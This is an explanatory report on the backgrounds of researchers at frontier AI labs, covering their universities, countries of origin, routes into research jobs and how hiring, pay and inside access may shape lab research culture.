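# Who works at frontier AI labs: the backgrounds and training of their researchers, and the effect on research culture

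## What is a frontier AI lab, and how could staff background shape its culture?

A frontier AI lab is one of the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Inside each lab, a fairly small group of researchers decides what to build next, how to test it and how much to tell outsiders. Prominent members of that group include physicists, winners of school mathematics and programming contests, and people who entered the field because they feared what AI might do. This mix of backgrounds may explain why the labs behave as they do, but the same people also earn a great deal of money and see results that nobody else sees, and either fact could produce the same behaviour.

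Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, used "frontier lab" for five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They chose the term partly because the companies often use it for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic work only on AI. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta runs its AI research alongside Facebook and Instagram. The rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. If the term covers companies "at or near" the frontier, it also includes the Chinese company DeepSeek, and membership changes as companies catch up or fall behind. None of these companies is known to publish a full census of its research staff, so information about who works there has to be pieced together from filings, job adverts, interviews and career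 profiles.

### Research jobs and headcount

Traditionally, a research scientist proposes ideas and designs experiments, and a research engineer builds the software to run them at scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have blurred the distinction by giving many people in both roles the same title, "member of technical staff". Job adverts still use the old names. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a third-party tracker, listed separate openings at OpenAI for researchers, research engineers and software engineers in August 2026.

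Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the blurring of research and engineering in an interview for Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Chen argued that a lab that ranks research science above engineering has "already lost the game", because a large model depends on many small gains in speed and numerical accuracy that engineers find. A tally of degrees that included only "research scientists" would therefore miss many of the people who shape the models.

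Total headcount misleads in the other direction, by overstating the number of researchers. In the same interview, Chen described OpenAI as "a company of 500 people", and the interviewer then established that this was only the research group in a company of thousands. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) put the whole workforce at 4,500, which would make research staff roughly one in nine. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That total includes sales staff, lawyers and everyone else, so a survey of Anthropic employees would also cover people who aren't researchers.

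Research staff also differ in whether they work on capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, or safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. Labs often recruit for the two separately (FirstIn's list included a "Researcher, Alignment" post that had stayed open for two years), but the work overlaps. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argued that the automated AI researcher the company hopes to build could also do safety research. Safety research also overlaps with an older field, "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy and accessibility. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found 161 empirical studies of people doing that work across industry, a far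 larger literature than the one on frontier labs.

### The first teams

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had finished a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London the year before, on how the brain handles memories of past events. Legg's doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", dealt with mathematical models of extremely intelligent agents. He and Hassabis met at the university's Gatsby unit, which studies the brain with mathematical and computational methods. Suleyman had left Oxford without a degree. The founders wanted methods general enough to work on almost anything. Their early programs learned to play Atari video games by trial and error from the pixels on the screen. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain group in 2023. By 2017 Legg supervised recruitment as well as leading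 safety work, so a founder who had written his thesis on superintelligence had a large say in who joined.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with a more mixed team. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from the University of Toronto and Google Brain. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, had held the same job at Stripe, a payments company. OpenAI (2015) listed seven other founding members alphabetically as "research engineers and scientists", without separating the two roles. They included Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Fortune (2015) called the group "a who's who in artificial intelligence". Its advisers included the academics Yoshua Bengio, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine.

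Anthropic followed in 2021, when a group left OpenAI to start it. Several of its seven co-founders had trained as physicists.

### Research culture

Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues (2017) define an organisation's culture as the shared values and basic assumptions that explain why it does what it does, which they place at a "perhaps preconscious" level. Outsiders cannot inspect assumptions at that level, so research culture is easier to study as a set of shared habits that leave traces: which problems a group chooses, what it accepts as evidence, what it publishes and how it treats dissent.

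OpenAI uses a spreadsheet to choose which problems to work on. Chen told Core Memory that every month or two, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects and divide computing power accordingly. He said exploratory work gets more computing power than training the finished models does. A researcher whose project ranks low may have to drop it, even if the idea is good.

In the accounts that Field and colleagues collected, labs and universities have different standards of evidence. A professor told them that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs remember objections from two and four years ago that turned out to be false. Both habits have weaknesses, because reviewers can dismiss a real trend for too long, and people who have watched one trend hold may expect the next one to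 hold too.

OpenAI has moved far from its original position on openness. Its 2015 announcement promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that the company would share any patents with the world. Even then, in the copy that Conn posted as *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders added a qualification about safety, wanting AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The text now on OpenAI's site reads "as possible". By 2025, 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly to themselves. OpenAI still publishes some research. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), it released new results in mathematics, computer science and physics, described the manuscripts as "raw research data",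 and let outside experts advise on how to release them.

Dissent is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that leaders raise worries about self-improving AI unprompted and encourage staff to think about them. A doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But encouraging staff to discuss a worry is weak evidence of how a lab treats an employee who wants a project stopped.

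### How background could matter

Field and colleagues found that most researchers at frontier labs saw a clear path to AI systems that automate AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample was small and not random. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed, and ten of those came through personal contacts, some made at MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. Still, the participants' explanations for the gap together cover most of the ways a lab could develop its own culture.

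One reason was that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider built a general theory on this kind of sorting. As Jackson and Chung explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008), he thought that "the attributes of people" fundamentally determine how an organisation behaves, and that those attributes grow more alike through a repeating cycle. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation hires those who resemble the people already there (selection), and those who fit badly leave (attrition). This can happen without anyone intending it. Founders matter a good deal because they choose the first colleagues, who then help to choose the next.

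The attraction step may be unusually strong at a lab with a declared mission. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public benefit purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That aim will appeal to some applicants and put off others. Sutskever's move from Google to OpenAI also fits this idea. In the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, he said that leaving Google was "an extremely difficult decision" because staying carried no risk.

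Effective altruism (EA) could also affect who wants to work at a lab. EA is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford and donors who compared charities by their results, and it came to treat reducing AI risk as one of its main priorities. Some lab founders had ties to it. A member may want to work in AI safety long before a recruiter calls, and may know people who can help them get a job. If enough recruits arrive this way, a lab will employ many people who were worried about AI before they worked on it.

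Schneider's theory concerns personality and interests, and a person's degree subject is only a rough guide to those. Jackson and Chung cite research linking people's choice of study to their personality, attitudes and style of thinking, but they also warn that psychological traits correlate only weakly with easily recorded demographic ones. Tests of the theory's attraction step have had mixed results. *Do People Make the Place?* reports on people choosing between job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement but not in the other needs measured, which gave the theory only weak support.

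Background could also shape a lab without any sorting by belief. People bring the methods they already know, and a team whose members mostly learned the same methods may come to see them as simply the way research is done. This may or may not harm the work. In the studies that Jackson and Chung review, mixed workforces had more conflict and higher turnover, but were also more innovative and made better strategic decisions.

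People also change after they arrive. Socialisation, the process by which newcomers take on the views and habits of those around them, could turn a sceptic into a believer even if the lab did not hire for belief. Encouragement from leaders, which lab researchers described, is one way this might happen. But socialisation takes time, and many staff are new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky puts median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months. The figure is low because the company has hired so fast, and does not necessarily mean that people leave quickly. Anthropic has also grown fast before, with The Information once reporting a rise from 85 employees to 300 within a year. So many newcomers may also change the views and habits of existing staff.

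### Pay and unpublished results

Two other explanations don't depend on background, and the more obvious is money. Staff cost Anthropic more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost it £258 million, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). These figures measure what employers spend across all kinds of staff, so a typical researcher's pay could be well above or below the average. The form of the pay matters as much as the amount. EconoTimes reported that stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the jump in Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026, and cash for $510 million. Someone paid largely in shares has a reason to believe in the company,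 and perhaps to keep quiet about its faults.

Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI does not match Meta's offers "dollar for dollar", and that people stay for a fraction of what Meta would pay. If so, pay is not their only reason for staying. But Chen was speaking as a recruiter in a bidding war, and he explained that staff "really believe in the upside", which is partly financial for those who hold shares.

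The other rival explanation is that lab researchers have earlier access to information, since they use models and read results months before anyone else does. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Staff who had watched it improve had evidence that a professor lacked. On this account, lab researchers expect fast progress because they have seen it, and a historian or a chemist given the same access would come to expect it too. The sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed drew nearly the opposite conclusion, pointing out that labs answer to investors instead of reviewers and so have a reason to exaggerate.

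All of these could be true at once, but they do not predict the same things.

| If this were the main cause | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Attraction and hiring | Recruits already differ from their former classmates and colleagues before they join, and change little afterwards |
| Attrition | People who leave hold different views from those who joined at the same time and stayed |
| Socialisation | New recruits resemble outsiders, then drift towards the views of their team |
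| Pay | Views follow the size of a person's shareholding, and researchers move to the highest bidder |
| Unpublished results | Views shift soon after a person gains access, whatever their training, and outsiders follow once the results are public |

Field and colleagues spoke to each participant only once, so they could not observe changes in anyone's views. Most current lab researchers thought the path to automated AI research was clear, but the four former lab researchers were divided. Doubters may have been more likely to leave. Alternatively, the former researchers may have become less convinced as the lab's social influence faded, after they sold their shares, or as their inside knowledge became outdated. Four people are too few to choose among these explanations. A study that could do so would need to question the same researchers before they applied, about a year after they joined,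 and again after they left.

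## Where did lab researchers study, and which countries do they come from?

OpenAI and Anthropic draw heavily on a few American universities, with Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, well ahead of the rest. Many AI researchers in the United States earned their first degrees abroad, often in China, and more than half of the authors at one of the field's main conferences now come from Chinese universities. DeepSeek mostly hires people who studied in China and stayed there. All of these findings come from outsiders' counts of publicly available information, and each method misses some researchers.

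### What outsiders can count

Online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, cover the most people. Anyone can search for users who list OpenAI as an employer and count their universities. But the results mix researchers with other staff, such as accountants and recruiters, nobody checks most of the entries, and a person with degrees from two universities may be counted twice. The mix of staff is also changing. Denain and Hutcheson, who analysed the labs' job adverts for the research group Epoch AI, found that sales hiring had risen sharply at both OpenAI and Anthropic within a year. A university could therefore rise in the rankings even if no more of its graduates became researchers at the labs.

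Author lists on technical reports more closely match the people who build the models, though they also include non-researchers, to a lesser extent. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the contributors to five DeepSeek papers. Of the 197 people named in the report on the company's V3 model, 30 were data annotators, who label examples for training, and 17 worked in business and compliance, so almost a quarter were not researchers in the usual sense. The method also works only for labs that name their authors.

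Conference papers allow comparisons between countries and over time. These comparisons usually use NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022. Many NeurIPS authors are academics who have never worked at a frontier lab. Lab researchers who stop publishing also disappear from the data, which matters more as labs become more secretive. If an American company told its staff to stop publishing, the data would show a fall in American talent even if nobody had moved.

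None of these sources records nationality. Analysts usually infer it from the country of a person's first degree, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called "a rough proxy for country of origin". By this rule, a Chinese citizen who went to Berkeley at 18 would be counted as American. Gender is harder to infer. Many Chinese given names look the same for men and women when written in Latin letters, so software that guesses gender from names would often be wrong about Chinese researchers, who make up much of the field. Reliable figures on women among lab researchers would require personnel records or a survey.

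### Which universities?

In December 2024, Mortensen (2024) counted 192 OpenAI employees who had studied at Stanford, or 13% of the total. Berkeley had 167, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 107, Carnegie Mellon 89 and Harvard 71. Oxford, with 40, was the only university outside the United States among the top fifteen. The count covered the whole workforce, including 94 people in product management and 87 in marketing.

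Later rankings look much the same. Business Insider's *New ranking* reported a chart built by workforce.ai, a company that tracks and verifies online professional profiles. The top four universities were again Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, though the article warned that the data did not cover all of OpenAI's staff. Sánchez Baquedano (2025), in *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities*, used figures from another data company, Harmonic, and found only American universities in the top ten. All three rankings probably depend on what the same people wrote about themselves online, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

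The closest thing to a university ranking for Anthropic combines it with OpenAI. In November 2025, the CV-writing company Resume Genius used LinkedIn's alumni tool to count people from 50 leading American colleges who had worked at either lab. Stanford had 589, Berkeley 520, MIT 300, Carnegie Mellon 255 and Harvard 231. These five accounted for more than half of the people counted, but the study left out all foreign universities, including Toronto, Cambridge and Tsinghua. It also included former employees, even those who had stayed only briefly.

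Raw counts like these favour large universities. Berkeley's total is almost three-quarters higher than MIT's, but Berkeley has roughly 45,000 students and MIT roughly 12,000. That is about 12 lab employees per thousand students at Berkeley and 25 at MIT. Current enrolment is only a proxy for the number of living alumni, but the gap is too wide for that to change the order. The adjusted figure is more useful to a student choosing a university, but the raw count probably matters more for research culture, because it determines how many colleagues took the same courses or had the same supervisors.

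Resume Genius adjusted for college size in its Google and Meta rankings by dividing by each college's total alumni on LinkedIn. Carnegie Mellon came first for both companies. About 2.6% of its alumni had worked at Google and 1.4% at Meta. Stanford, which leads the raw count for OpenAI and Anthropic, came third for Google and fourth for Meta. But these figures include people who sell advertising or build phones, so they are weak evidence about the education of AI researchers at Meta or at Google DeepMind, which developed in London. College Transitions' *Top Feeders to Tech and Silicon Valley* has the same limitation. It ranks universities both by raw numbers and per thousand graduates, using nearly 30,000 entry-level employees at 15 technology companies, which don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

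Distance from the labs, rather than the labs' interest in prestige, may explain a good part of the rankings. In the Resume Genius data, 1.4% of University of Washington alumni had worked at Microsoft, whose headquarters are nearby, compared with 0.3% of Stanford alumni. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, within an hour or so of Stanford and Berkeley, which also have large AI research groups. Separating the effects of location, expertise and reputation would require data on the applicants the labs rejected, which no outsider has.

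### Which countries?

The longest-running evidence on where researchers come from began with MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. Its report *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared NeurIPS authors in 2019 with those in 2022. The share with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%. The United States was still the most common place to work, and its lead was larger among the top 2% of researchers than among the rest.

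In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* extended the series to 2025. By then, 57% of authors had a first degree from China and 13% had one from the United States. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%, while the share working in China rose from 27% to 41%.

Some of this change may come from the method. The earlier editions used small random samples (675 authors for 2019), while the new one used AI tools to classify more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. Changes in publishing habits may also explain some of it. Google was the leading institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Peking University may have overtaken Google by doing more good research, or Google may have published less of its own. The conference data cannot separate these two explanations, and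 the difference matters to anyone who wants to know where frontier models come from.

But the growth in Chinese graduates is too large for publishing habits alone to explain. In 2025, 69% of authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Chinese graduates' share of the authors working in the United States also rose, by four percentage points, so American institutions depend on them more than before. Both shares could rise because the total number of Chinese graduates grew so quickly.

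For every author with an American first degree who worked in China, 30 with Chinese degrees worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Overall, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729. More Chinese graduates now stay at home, and the Carnegie Endowment suggests this is because China's AI industry offers more jobs and American visa rules have become stricter, particularly for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering.

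Other countries supply far fewer people. South Korea kept 77% of its graduates, and its technical university KAIST rose to third among institutions. Europe kept 60%, and Oxford and ETH Zurich dropped out of the top 30. India's share of authors fell by two percentage points, and fewer Indian researchers worked in the United States.

### How foreign graduates reach American labs

Knowing that a conference author has a Chinese degree and an American job doesn't tell us whether they work at OpenAI or a small college. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, studied a group closer to lab researchers by following 1,757 people who completed AI doctorates at top American universities. They used career histories, interviews, and surveys of students and their supervisors. Over half of the graduates had earned their first degree abroad. Almost 30% came from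 low- and middle-income countries in Asia, mainly India and China.

The supply of such students grew quickly because their home countries expanded undergraduate teaching faster than research. China admitted about 1 million university students in 1998 and over 9 million in 2020. American doctoral programmes offered these students a legal way into the United States. Student visas have no annual limit, whereas the main work visa, the H-1B, is capped at 85,000 a year and allocated by a lottery in which about 42% of entries succeeded for 2022. Foreign graduates of American universities can also work for a limited time without an H-1B, so an employer can enter them in the lottery several times.

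Fry and Glennon argue that relationships within universities, as well as visas, help people move from one stage to the next, beginning with admission. An American admissions committee may not know how to judge a transcript from a university in Wuhan or Kanpur, but a professor who grew up in the applicant's country often does. Foreign students, particularly those from Asia's poorer countries, had supervisors from their own country more often than they would have under random assignment.

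During the doctorate, students whose supervisors had ties to industry were more likely to do industry work themselves, and this link was stronger for Asian students than for Americans. Fry and Glennon attribute the difference to American students having other ways to hear about openings. Internships also help determine who gets a job, because a company unsure about an applicant's earlier education can watch that person work for a summer. Among graduates employed at top AI firms, the Asian graduates were much more likely to have entered through an internship.

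This evidence shows only associations, and a student who already wanted a job at Google might well choose a supervisor with friends there. Foreign students reported stronger interest in industry before they started their doctorates. In Schneider's terms, some of the attraction to the labs happens years before anyone applies to one. The study also excludes people who reach a lab without an American doctorate, and so misses much of Google DeepMind's British and European recruitment.

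Fry and Glennon give the example of Meta's Superintelligence Lab, which hired 11 leading AI scientists when it launched in 2025. All were immigrants, and nearly all had doctorates from American universities. These 11 are not a representative sample of Meta's researchers, but they show that a researcher trained at an American university may come from another country. The reliance on foreign staff could also affect dissent, since researchers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer risk more by resigning in protest.

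### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from overseas. The world's 50 best experts might not be in China, he added, but "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves". College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* quotes this remark and a report that DeepSeek regularly holds recruitment events at Peking and Zhejiang universities. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, DeepSeek, like other Chinese labs, prefers candidates born around 1998 with no more than five years of work experience. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a translated interview with Liang, contrasts DeepSeek's hiring with that of rivals who spent heavily on returnees.

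Zegart and Johnston tested the "home-grown" description by looking up the 223 contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that links researchers to their publications and institutions. It had affiliations for 201 of them. Of those, 197 had at least one Chinese affiliation, and 111 (55%) had only Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine, or about a quarter, had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

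Inside China, the largest group, 53 people, had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with well over a hundred research institutes. Peking University followed with 21 and Tsinghua with 16. A few well-known institutions also lead the OpenAI rankings, but those are all in the United States.

These career histories may contain errors because OpenAlex can confuse researchers who share a name, and many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. The American institutions in Zegart and Johnston's list include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and FuelCell Energy, which are unlikely affiliations for people who build language models. College Towns searched for DeepSeek authors one at a time, using personal websites and professional profiles, and sometimes found quite different career histories.

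| DeepSeek author | Career in Zegart and Johnston | Education in College Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years with UCLA and Optica, a scientific society in Washington | University of Science and Technology of China, then a doctorate at Tsinghua |
| Daya Guo | Moves between China, Britain and the United States | Sun Yat-sen University, with a doctorate run jointly with Microsoft Research Asia |
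| Peiyi Wang | Moved from China to the United States and stayed | Tianjin University, then a doctorate at Peking University |

Some of these differences may arise because a researcher can be affiliated with a university without earning a degree there, or can spend a few months abroad as a student without mentioning it on a website. But it is hard to see how Wang could have settled in the United States while contributing to all five DeepSeek papers. The same doubt applies to Liang, whom Zegart and Johnston describe as moving repeatedly between the two countries, but who earned both degrees at Zhejiang University according to College Towns.

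Errors of this kind mostly add foreign posts to careers that had none, so the true share of purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 55%. College Towns identified the degrees of 12 of the 18 "core contributors" to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. All 12 had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. On other papers, it found two authors with foreign doctorates, one from Monash University in Australia and one from the University of Texas at Austin.

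Mistaken identities also weaken Zegart and Johnston's claim that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had suggested. They found a median of 249 citations per DeepSeek author, against 338 for the 265 people credited on a report about OpenAI's o1 model. The DeepSeek authors had a slightly higher median h-index, 7 against 6. (An h-index of 7 means that a person has seven papers with at least seven citations each.) Those medians suggest that the two groups are fairly similar. But the DeepSeek authors averaged 61 publications each, which is remarkably high for a company that prefers people in their twenties. Records that merge two or three people would inflate the average in this way.

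In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, published an update by the same two researchers, covering seven DeepSeek papers and their 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had held an American affiliation at some point. The share with purely Chinese careers had barely changed, although the author list had grown by more than half. The median number of citations had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers had cited DeepSeek's papers so often.

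Some of these researchers had ties to American companies even though they studied in China. Guo's joint doctorate was with Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing, and Xie had been an intern there. Several people who had supervised or worked with DeepSeek's staff when they were students were also Microsoft researchers. By contrast, most of the supervisors College Towns traced at Chinese universities had trained in China themselves.

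If shared training makes a research group more uniform, DeepSeek should be more uniform than its American rivals, since its staff are close in age and mostly come from Chinese universities. Almost nothing is known about whether they also share a view of AI risk. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers at frontier labs, but their list of labs did not include DeepSeek. In July 2026, Liang spoke to investors about the company's culture, its approach to open source, its technical plans and the competition. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, published a translated account and portrayed him as focused on artificial general intelligence and free of the distractions of ordinary internet businesses. That doesn't show how much his staff worry about the result. Foreign visitors to Chinese labs have described researchers who feared job losses and had little concern about an AI takeover, but those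 accounts rest on a few conversations, and the researchers may have been more guarded with foreign guests than with each other.

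## What training leads to a research job, and is a PhD needed?

Frontier labs hire researchers without PhDs, and OpenAI advertises for them. Alec Radford, who was lead author on OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018, had only a bachelor's degree. A doctorate in machine learning is still the most established way in, because it gives an employer several years of published work to judge. Other researchers arrive as professors, software engineers, start-up founders, trainees from other sciences or students who haven't yet graduated. Most of the evidence on these routes comes from job adverts, outsiders' counts and recruiters' public remarks.

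### The machine learning PhD

An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years. The student learns to find unanswered questions that one person could answer, and to design experiments that would expose a wrong answer. Conferences send each paper to anonymous reviewers, who look for mistakes and reject most submissions, so students get used to strangers criticizing their work. By graduation, a lab can judge the student's work by reading the papers, running the code and calling the supervisor. It may also have seen the student work as an intern, a route that Fry and Glennon found especially common among Asian graduates at top AI firms.

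Few students get to train a very large model, because universities can't afford the computing power. Feinberg, the engineer who gives career advice in *Google DeepMind Distinguished Engineer*, acknowledges that labs want experience with frontier models that only labs can provide. He suggests mastering one specific skill that a lab needs. He advises students starting university to take difficult, proof-based mathematics courses and to program, using AI coding tools only for tasks they already know how to do.

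Most new AI PhDs in North America now go into industry. In 2011, 40.9% took jobs in companies and 41.6% stayed in academia, according to Stanford University's AI Index. By 2022 the figures were 70.7% and 20%. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gave no later figures. The 2022 figures mostly describe people who graduated before ChatGPT came out, and "industry" includes banks and carmakers, so they don't show how many graduates reached a frontier lab.

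### Professors on leave

Professors have the longest research records. A lab can read decades of their papers and see what became of their students, and it gains someone who has chosen problems for a whole research group. But a professor may not have written much code for years, or may never have worked on a model as large as the lab's. Taking leave lets the professor and the lab try working together while the university holds the professor's job open.

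Companies have long recruited professors. In 2013, Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, sold a start-up from his academic lab to Google and moved there with two of his graduate students, according to the University of Chicago's *Attention and money is all you need*. One of them, Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin documented 211 departures of AI academics from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of those academics, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups.

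The number of professors leaving for AI companies rose in 2026, according to The Information, whose reporting 张 summarised in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. A rough count by The Atlantic, cited by 爱范儿, found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. The count includes people who arrived years ago, so it doesn't show how much faster professors are leaving now.

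Some of these academics study the effects of AI instead of building it. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names three economists who had published work on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI. Alexander Imas went to Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek went to Anthropic. All three were on leave from their universities, as was the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

Pay explains part of the movement. According to 爱范儿, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research tracked about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Annual pay for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The top 1% in industry went from earning about twice as much as the top 1% in universities to about five times as much.

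But computing power may matter more to most professors, who are not in the top 1%. Academic labs working alone built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s. When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed its data, computing power and budget to do safety research on frontier models.

Before ChatGPT, the leading labs often let established academics keep a part-time university post, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Bari, of New York University, told Fortune that competition for talent had made such arrangements rarer, but other professors had noticed no difference.

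Nobody yet knows how many of those now on leave will return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who joined labs on sabbatical to stay there. He said anyone who has used a company's equipment would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have so little. The working paper offers some support for this, as it found that about 70% of the people who moved to industry were still in companies five years later. However, that group includes people who had resigned, and people on leave may return more often.

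### What universities lose

Gonzalez told The Information that academics should spend time in industry, learn things they could not have learned on campus, and bring them back to the classroom. If they don't come back, students lose the benefit. Researchers under 40 were also about six times as likely as older colleagues to leave universities, according to the working paper, so universities are losing many of the people who could have taught for longest.

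When a professor moves to a lab, students may lose connections as well as teaching. The professor can still recruit former students, but is no longer there to admit new ones or introduce them to other employers.

Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, argues that the flow of talent to companies with closed models will weaken the West in open models, which anyone can download and modify. She thinks this is the part of the field where the West most needs to compete with China. Among the recent departures, one of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford had developed an open model called Marin 32B, and Jain had worked on training methods for small open models. But few professors who stay will have the computing power to build a competitive large model. Her stronger point is probably that open models depend on published methods, and academics publish theirs.

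Open-source software may suffer for a different reason. The Linux Foundation points out that the Berkeley labs behind Spark and Ray, two widely used tools for spreading large computations across many machines, planned over five years. A professor can commit to a project for that long, but a company researcher may not be able to, and the employer decides whether anyone else can use the result.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (September 2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned that AI expertise is concentrating in a "Silicon Tower". Both had seen friends and colleagues leave for the labs. They cited OpenAI's own figures, according to which AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day that the median researcher there works. Lab staff also use models months before the public can. Chandar and Frazier argue that as professors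 and students join the labs, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

People who stay outside the labs can't see the newest models. An academic who joins a lab learns more about what AI can do, but may also acquire shares in the company and a duty of confidentiality. These ties matter especially for economists on leave, because governments and journalists may treat them as independent experts on the effects of AI while an AI company employs them.

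### Engineers and founders

A lab can easily inspect a software engineer's work by looking at systems they have built and seeing how quickly they solve a programming problem. Someone who has kept thousands of machines running together may be more useful on a large training run than a new PhD. But the engineer may not have learned how to tell a real improvement from chance, or which comparison an experiment needs. Because OpenAI and Anthropic give engineers and scientists the same job title, someone hired to speed up other people's experiments can start proposing experiments without formally changing jobs.

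A lab can judge founders by whether anybody wanted their product. Running a start-up also teaches people to drop a failing idea quickly, which a doctoral student three years into a thesis may be reluctant to do. But customers rarely ask founders to explain why something works, and researchers need to know why it works before they can build on it.

Startups.RIP's *Where YC Founders Went Next* lists 105 founders who went through Y Combinator, a programme that invests in new companies, and had links to OpenAI (70) or Anthropic (35) by July 2026. These totals support few conclusions about research, because the list includes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a weekend in 2023. Others build developer tools or worked on strategy, though some have technical jobs close to research, such as testing how well models search for information.

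In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe "reverse-acquihires", in which a technology firm hires a start-up's leading staff and leaves the company behind. They cite a report that Meta offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a firm that trained AI agents to use computers. They think offers like this may lead experts on more modest salaries to reconsider their careers.

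### Residencies

A residency is a paid, fixed-term post in which a lab trains people from other fields to do AI research. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) offered $18,300 a month for six months in San Francisco, plus equity. Residents join a research team as full-time employees, work on its current problems under senior researchers, and learn to design and run experiments.

OpenAI invited applications from self-taught engineers, founders and independent researchers, and from people in physics, mathematics, neuroscience and quantitative research. It wanted strong technical ability "regardless of formal credentials". Success in an olympiad, an international contest for school students, could count as evidence of that ability.

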